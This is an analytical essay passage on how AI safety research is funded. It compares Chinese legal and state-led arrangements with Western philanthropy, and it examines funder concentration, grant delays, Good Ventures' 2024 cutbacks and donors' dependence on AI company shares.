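Two laws make it hard to set up something like MATS or METR in China. The Charity Law of 2016 gave charities a clear legal status and tax benefits, and in return required them to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. It also requires charitable work to follow the leadership of the Communist Party. Corvino treats this wording as part of the 2016 law, while EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) dates it to a 2023 amendment. Under this system, paying young people to study a danger that officials have not yet accepted is riskier for a donor than funding a cause the state already approves of.

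The Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, probably matters more. Public security authorities oversee foreign nonprofits, which must either register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner. For temporary projects, the money has to pass through the partner's bank account. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits got 80–90% of their money from abroad before the law and 80–90% from within China a few years afterwards. Even if Coefficient Giving had $100 million to spare for Chinese researchers, it might have no practical way to pay them.

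### Who does the work in China

Without donors, the state organises most AI safety work in China. Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institute, has a dedicated safety programme. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, in 2025 the lab and Concordia AI, an organisation that follows and promotes AI safety there, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI and an analysis of those risks. Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also develop their own language models, so safety research at both competes for staff and computers with work on making AI more capable.

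Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai lab, also chairs the AI safety working group of the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the group's vice-chairs include people from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and from the national computer emergency response centre. Zhou has called for preparing for the risks of advanced AI before they arrive. The committee's priorities for 2026 include the safety of AI agents, but also data security and chatbots that imitate people. This work is serious, but it offers few openings to young researchers with unusual ideas about how AI might go wrong.

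China's counterpart to the British and American institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China. It has done much less to create jobs, since it began in February 2025 as a network of people who already worked at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy and similar places, with no staff or budget of its own. It nevertheless appears in the 2025 headcount with 10 FTE.

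Companies pay for a different kind of safety work, the kind that gets a product approved. A firm that wants to launch an AI product to the Chinese public must first get onto a government list, which has more than 6,000 entries. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors who help with the filing, and more formal firms whose whole business is safety. Their customers have much less reason to pay for research on systems that don't exist yet. Larger companies may become more important employers. ByteDance has a new safety department, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. But AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though compliance was also patchy elsewhere.

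Even so, Chinese research is growing. EconoTimes reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up 58% from about 36 in June 2025. Two single months are a weak basis for a trend, however, since conference deadlines can easily add 20 papers. Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The 2025 headcount includes only one clearly Chinese technical group, with 10 FTE, so the "global" series in the table is mostly Western.

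### Which account China supports

Corvino's account fits best with the view that money lets interested people act. The people he met were already interested in AI safety but lacked a salary. If money simply followed interest, a Chinese donor should have noticed them by now, though the law could explain why none has.

However, the growth in papers in China happened with almost no philanthropy, so some researchers clearly can turn to AI safety without a donor. But most of the groups are at universities, where machine learning professors, unlike new graduates, already have a salary, students and computers, and can change topic without leaving their jobs. China seems to lack a way into the field for people without a post, the group for whom the Long-Term Future Fund and MATS made the most visible difference in the West. State research grants may also have paid for some of the professors' work,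 and without figures for those grants, nobody can say how much of the growth would have happened through interest alone.

However, some evidence suggests that interest in AI safety is limited in China. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people there see warnings of an AI catastrophe as remote and Western. They tend to assume that the government could deal with a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. If that view is common among computer science students, a sudden supply of AI safety fellowships would mostly attract people who wanted a fellowship, not people interested in the subject.

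Weak interest in China could result from the lack of funding. In the West, donors paid for student groups, career advice and introductory courses long before most of the people who used them were ready for a research job. China has had much less funding of this kind. Its case is therefore also consistent with the view that money creates interest, and can't by itself show which explanation is right.

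In China, the rules that keep money away from independent organisations also limit what those organisations may do. Corvino suspects that Beijing would not allow much foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for worrying about AI. A Chinese billionaire who sincerely wanted to found an independent institute would still need the government to tolerate it. Comparing China with the West therefore shows the combined effect of money and permission.

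This evidence also relies heavily on one observer. Corvino knows the country and spoke off the record to people who might not have answered a survey, but someone who writes about AI safety will naturally meet others who care about it. His essay is good evidence that some people wanted to enter the field and couldn't, but he doesn't say how many, so a donor can't tell from it whether there are 50 or 5,000. His claim that independent safety work has "basically no money" may well be right, but it is a judgement, since there is no record of what those groups receive.

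MATS could narrow that down a little by counting its applicants from Chinese universities. The funding gap may also soon become much wider, since Corvino expects Western philanthropy for AI safety to pass $1 billion a year by 2027. If money is what lets interested people act, full-time posts should grow much faster in the West than in China. If posts at Chinese universities and companies grew just as fast, philanthropy would look less necessary than Corvino thinks.

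## Dependence on a few funders and the risk to careers

Researchers in the West can apply to a kind of donor that barely exists in China, but one donor supplies most of the money. People who enter the field on a grant therefore take a risk that most employees don't, and the size of that risk affects who is able to enter.

### How concentrated the money is

Manifund's funder bulletin estimates what the main private funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they will give in 2026. It has only one yearly figure each for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so the table uses that figure for both years. Lightcone Commons is a new platform on which Tallinn, Moskovitz and other donors choose from a shared pool of applications.

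| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 226 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | – | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 89 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | – | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 27 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | – | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 234 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | – | 3 |
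| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **554** | | **1,793** |

Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the money in 2025, and its share should fall to 56% in 2026. Economists often summarise such figures with the Herfindahl index:

Herfindahl index = sum over all funders of (funder's share of the money)²

effective number of funders = 1 ÷ Herfindahl index

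Four funders of equal size have an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so their effective number is 1/0.25 = 4. If one of them gave 97% of the money and the others 1% each, the effective number would be about 1.06, which is closer to what an applicant would experience than a count of four.

The index of funding concentration was 0.54 in 2025, and Coefficient Giving's share contributed 0.52 of that. The eight active funders were therefore equivalent to about 1.8 funders of equal size. The forecasts for 2026 give an index of 0.37, equivalent to 2.7 funders of equal size.

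Much of that improvement depends on the OpenAI Foundation. The $250 million figure for the foundation is a guess, based on $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion across all its causes. Its AI programme also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Without the foundation, the effective number for 2026 would be 2.1, about the same as for the three largest donors in 2023.

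Some money appears in the table twice because funders give to one another. For example, Moskovitz pays for part of what Lightcone Commons distributes. But even if he paid for all $20 million, adding that to Coefficient Giving's money would raise its share of the 2026 total only from 56% to 57%. The $400 million for 2025 is a bigger source of error because it includes only the grants Coefficient Giving has made public.

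Funding is less concentrated when measured by the number of grants than by dollars. Manifund made slightly more grants than Coefficient Giving in 2025, but its average grant was about $26,000, compared with $1.8 million for Coefficient Giving. Among the four funders with a known number of grants, the effective number of funders is 2.9 when each grant counts equally. Someone who needs a few months' living costs therefore has more places to apply than someone who wants to pay a team.

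### How one refusal can lead to others

Having several funders protects an applicant only if they decide independently. In the year to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund approved about 30% of applications. If three funders each approved 30% and decided independently, an applicant would have a 34% chance (0.7³) of being rejected by all three. If the other two copied the first funder's decision, the chance would be 70%.

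In the discussion of *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a former manager of the fund said that its managers had little time and so relied heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions. Applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. For new organisations with large budgets, the managers also tended to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion.

A funder's delay can do as much damage as a refusal. AI Safety Support, a small nonprofit, ran out of money in 2023 while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application. A few weeks before its head announced the closure, a private donor had considered paying for another year but hesitated, mainly because the fund hadn't decided. The donor assumed this meant the fund had concerns about the project.

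In fact the fund was short of money. It would already have rejected the application if the project had been below its usual standard, but the head of AI Safety Support learned this only after announcing the closure. Burnout also contributed to the decision to close, so a prompt answer might not have saved the organisation, but it would have let the head correct the donor's mistake.

Funding decisions also rest with few people. For a time after November 2022, only one person at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) worked mainly on grants for technical research. The organization has since grown to about 70 staff working on AI safety, nearly two-thirds of the staff at all the funders in the table. An applicant may now find a more sympathetic reviewer there, but the reviewers still share a strategy and a main donor.

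Muehlhauser wrote that he knew specific things about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees that made him doubt them, and a reader suggested that Coefficient Giving pass on more of what it knew. Sharing such information between funders could prevent some bad grants, but it would also spread one funder's mistakes to the others, and the applicant would probably never learn what the mistake was.

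### Short grants and long waits

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of its successor. The average was about $43,000. That would pay someone for about seven months at $75,000 a year, or about ten weeks at $220,000 a year, the rate one of its grantees was to receive. *The grant decision boundary*, a lightly fictionalised list of applications that the fund only just accepted or rejected, includes a six-month stipend to continue independent research.

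Applicants usually heard back fairly quickly. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* gives a median wait of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. But the average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people waited much longer.

These waits use up a researcher's runway, the time their money will last. Someone on a six-month (26-week) stipend who expects an answer in 54 days has to apply again by week 18, or by week 14 to leave a month to look for other work after a refusal. Applying by week 14 means showing what they have achieved when little more than half the grant is over.

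Other funders can be slower. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had usually taken two to three months to decide, but Manifund once waited about five months for its decision on a request for up to $1.2 million, and received $90,000. Someone with a six-month stipend who expected a five-month wait would have to reapply in the first month. The fund also lets some of its advisers make small grants quickly on their own judgement.

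The head of AI Safety Support thought uncertainty did more harm than delay. An applicant who expects an answer in 90 days and gets it in 85 can plan around the wait, but one who expects it in 30 days and gets it in 35 spends the last week wondering whether to send a reminder. Fixed deadlines would help, but the Long-Term Future Fund had dropped fixed rounds so that people could apply at any time, and its chair believed this had brought in good projects that other funders missed.

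For someone who already depends on a grant, the most worrying decision is whether it will be renewed. The head of AI Safety Support knew a grantee who got funding for one year but not for a second. Although this was legally an unsuccessful application, in practice it was like being fired without severance pay by a manager the grantee had never met.

Some applicants had better experiences. According to figures for all the funds in the same organisation, EA Funds, the average wait was about 25 days over one three-month period, and applicants who filled in a feedback form rated the process between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5. People driven away by the process may have been less likely to fill in the form. Some former grantees told the head of AI Safety Support that they had received money more than once but had left their projects, or the field, rather than apply again.

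The need to keep raising money can also affect the research itself. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger thezvi (2025) argues that people who must regularly justify their existence become less productive and less willing to choose ambitious projects, because they have to make their work easy for others to judge. The post recommends unconditional grants to people who have already done good work. Thezvi has relevant experience, having recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, but is not a neutral source, since thezvi lives on unconditional support from anonymous donors.

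When funding comes too late, some people choose something safer. The Transformative AI Fund's announcement mentions a doctorate or a secure job as the likely alternatives. This isn't necessarily a loss to the field, because a doctoral student can work on AI safety. But slow decisions favour applicants who need the money least, because people with rent to pay and no savings often can't wait three months for an answer.

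Returning to academia after several years on grants may also be difficult. There is little direct evidence on how appointment committees treat this experience. Papers at major conferences should count in a candidate's favour, but independent researchers also publish on forums such as LessWrong, and a committee outside the field may give those posts little weight. Researchers who return to an earlier subject may also face the pivot penalty, the drop in impact that tends to follow a change of research direction.

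### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

A grantee can also lose support without doing anything wrong. In 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, announced that it would stop funding several "sub-causes". These accounted for less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of the spending in any one area.

Good Ventures wasn't short of money and planned to keep increasing its grants in most of its existing areas. It explained that every new subject took up its leaders' time and energy, and that it had spread them too thin. It also said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was probably giving up significant opportunities to do good. Grantees who had persuaded Open Philanthropy's experts could therefore still lose their funding because of a decision by Good Ventures.

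Neither organisation published a full list of what it was leaving. People in the affected communities said the areas included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, human genetic engineering, some right-leaning political work, and research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. They also named groups connected with the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear thinking that overlaps heavily with AI safety. These included the summer programmes SPARC and ESPR, groups recruiting people to AI safety in the Czech Republic, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

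Cutting a few grants entirely can end a project, whereas saving the same total by cutting every grant by 5% would have done little harm.

People disagree about how far the restrictions reached. One critic said that an organisation could lose support for all its work if more than a small part of it was in an excluded area, and that several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed this. Muehlhauser later complained of a growing number of misconceptions about what his part of Open Philanthropy would fund. Even a misconception can change what people work on, because someone who believes that the largest funder dislikes a subject may never apply.

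By October 2025 Good Ventures had eased some of the restrictions. It was again willing to support work on the moral status of AI systems, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. But a researcher with only enough money for six months could not have waited for the change, and nobody knows how many had already moved to another subject.

Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and acknowledged that heavy reliance on one funder was a structural risk. Good Ventures had no obligation to fund these subjects indefinitely. The subjects were vulnerable because so few other donors supported them.

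### Funding and ambition

Funders also influence research without rejecting anyone, because applicants try to guess what funders will accept. In 2026 Dan Braun, who works on interpretability, wrote that he wished the typical AI safety researcher were much more ambitious, but that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". He wanted to thank people who had taken risks on difficult ideas and received little money or credit for it.

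Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed about jobs, since many are at AI companies that steer people towards whatever problems matter at the moment. He mostly disagreed about funding. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had tried its ambitious theoretical work, but thought interpretability had probably harmed the field by taking people away from better projects. He could not name an ambitious direction he wished the field encouraged more, and thought many LessWrong readers were too quick to believe in new ones.

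Braun then narrowed his claim, saying that all the directions he had in mind had received some money and that Coefficient Giving seemed to be trying to support such work. His example was Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a brain. Braun thought Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much at an AI company by doing less ambitious research. Shlegeris pointed out that Byrnes did have funding.

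By this point they agreed on most of the facts but still disagreed about whether ambitious research deserves more support. If Shlegeris is right that much of it isn't very promising, a funder that rejects it is doing its job. Neither offered a list of rejected proposals that would let others judge. Each also had some stake in the question, since Braun works on the subject Shlegeris was criticising, and Stan reports that Shlegeris's organisation runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

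Braun gave a plausible reason for bias, which he thought applied to every science. A project with no results to show for several years is hard to assess, especially if the researcher has no conventional record. Short grants make this worse, because a researcher who has to apply for renewal in week 18 will be tempted to choose a problem that yields a result by then.

Some funders look for more ambitious work. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* favors technical research that might still apply to AI far more capable than people. Tallinn supports efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits and off-switches. This variety is valuable, but it means the effective number of funders for a particular subject can be well below the 2.7 for the field as a whole. Only one or two of the funders in the table may want the work a given researcher does.

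### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Donors may also have less to give if AI companies lose value. *AI stocks could crash* warned in 2024 that the wealth of many AI safety donors rose and fell with AI shares. Good Ventures appeared to hold shares in Meta, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. A crash in AI would probably come when other shares were also falling, so donors' capital could halve.

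If all the funders in the table halved their giving for 2026, they would still give about $900 million, well above the 2025 total of $554 million. So a crash wouldn't necessarily return the field to its earlier size. It would most endanger people whose employers had hired them expecting budgets to stay high or keep rising, as happened to young biologists after the doubling of the NIH budget.

This exposure is about to grow. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that valuation, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a new public benefit fund.

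In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* had put the same founders' pledges at about $38 billion. Their value roughly tripled in about nine months without any new pledges, and it could fall just as fast. If the founders gave away 5% of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million annually. If the share price fell by 50%, that amount would drop to $280 million.

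Many employees have made similar bets with their own money. *Most donors get risk wrong* reports that Anthropic staff could sell some of their shares in April, but so many staff held on that buyers couldn't get all the shares they wanted. Holding on paid off very well, but it also left people who may become important donors with most of their wealth in one company.

The OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for 14% of the private money expected in 2026, is exposed too. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its ability to give depends on a single company whose products many of its potential grantees would want to test or criticise.

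None of this makes a repeat of the FTX collapse likely. Transformer points out that Anthropic sells a real product and that, even if its shares crashed, grantees wouldn't have to return donations that staff had made from legitimately earned shares. A fall in share prices would mainly threaten future grants, which matters most to someone whose grant is about to end and less to an organisation with two years' money in the bank.

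The timing of the new money is also uncertain. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. Even then, the shortage of grantmakers may delay grants further, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new funding may take years to spend. Someone who leaves a job now because they expect this funding may run out of money before it reaches them.

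Donors from AI companies may also prefer research that doesn't threaten those companies. Transformer expects little of the money from Anthropic shares to reach groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, or MIRI. The executive director of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason. Coefficient Giving might also have rejected the group because it thought the campaign ineffective. Transformer, which reports the accusation, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

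The conflict of interest is clearer for people who audit AI companies. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviewers and requires that they have no financial interest in the company. Yet Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the writing of the policy, has noted that the company's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. An auditor could worry about losing that funding even if no donor tried to influence its work. Nonprofits could reduce the problem by publishing how much of their money comes from people with shares in AI companies, though they would still depend on that money.

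### More donors or more deciders

The obvious remedy is to find more funders. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* described the organisation's turn towards working with other donors as a major change of direction. By early 2026 it had raised more than $300 million from them, but for global health rather than AI safety. Now called Coefficient Giving, it invites anyone who can give more than $250,000 a year to contribute to its funds.

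Money from new donors protects grantees against the loss of any one donor, but it does less to protect them against an adviser's mistakes if the donors all follow the same adviser. Ten people who give through Coefficient Giving, for example, all rely on the judgement of the same staff. Donors who know a subject well could do more to diversify funding by supporting people they know of whom larger funders have missed, as thezvi recommends.

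Lightcone Commons tries to separate funding projects from judging them. Several evaluators rank projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total giving. An applicant who fails to impress one evaluator can still succeed with another, though some evaluators are likely to know one another well.

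Lightspeed Grants, an earlier version of Lightcone Commons, was an attempt to reduce reliance on Open Philanthropy, the largest funder. It distributed about $10 million but didn't continue, partly because its organisers would have needed roughly $500,000 a year to run it and Open Philanthropy declined to pay. Lightcone Commons normally charges fees totalling 5% of the money it distributes, which would bring in about $1 million on $20 million of grants.

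A funder can close and still help its applicants, as the Long-Term Future Fund did. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and similar projects, and gave about $900,000 to the Transformative AI Fund. It also sent applications to Lightcone Commons when applicants had agreed to share them, so those applicants didn't need to apply again.

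But the same announcement gives a reason to doubt that more money will solve the problem for individuals. Its author, who led the fund, found that grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics took too much time and created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund. New funders with more money may well prefer organisations for the same reason. The Transformative AI Fund does plan to support individuals, with most grants below $150,000, but has warned that its first months will be slow.

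### Skills and company jobs

Many researchers could find other work if their grants ended. Someone who has spent two years testing language models can write software, run experiments and explain the results, skills that AI companies and many other employers will pay for. Losing a grant is therefore less of a risk to that person's career than to that of a biologist whose expertise depends on one laboratory. People who have specialised in AI policy, running training programmes or abstract theories of alignment face a greater risk than those who test models, since fewer employers want their skills.

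A researcher who joins a company to escape a dominant funder may become dependent on a dominant employer instead. Company jobs pay much more, and employees don't have to apply for their salaries every six months, but they give up some freedom to choose their subject, as Shlegeris acknowledged. One critic estimates that more than half of the field's people, weighted by talent, already work at leading AI companies, and thinks the companies' incentives influence the whole field's opinion of how hard alignment is.

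Company jobs also offer little protection against a crash in AI shares. A crash that reduced donors' wealth would also make it harder for AI companies to raise money, and they might cut their safety teams. Grantees would then be competing for work with former company staff who have stronger CVs. Tenured professors would be much safer, and government posts would at least depend on politics rather than share prices.

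Funders could also reduce the risk directly by making a final payment to grantees whose grants they decide not to renew. Three months' pay for someone on $100,000 a year would cost $25,000. A grantee who knew this money was available could wait until the grant ended to look for another job, and might be more willing to try something that could fail.
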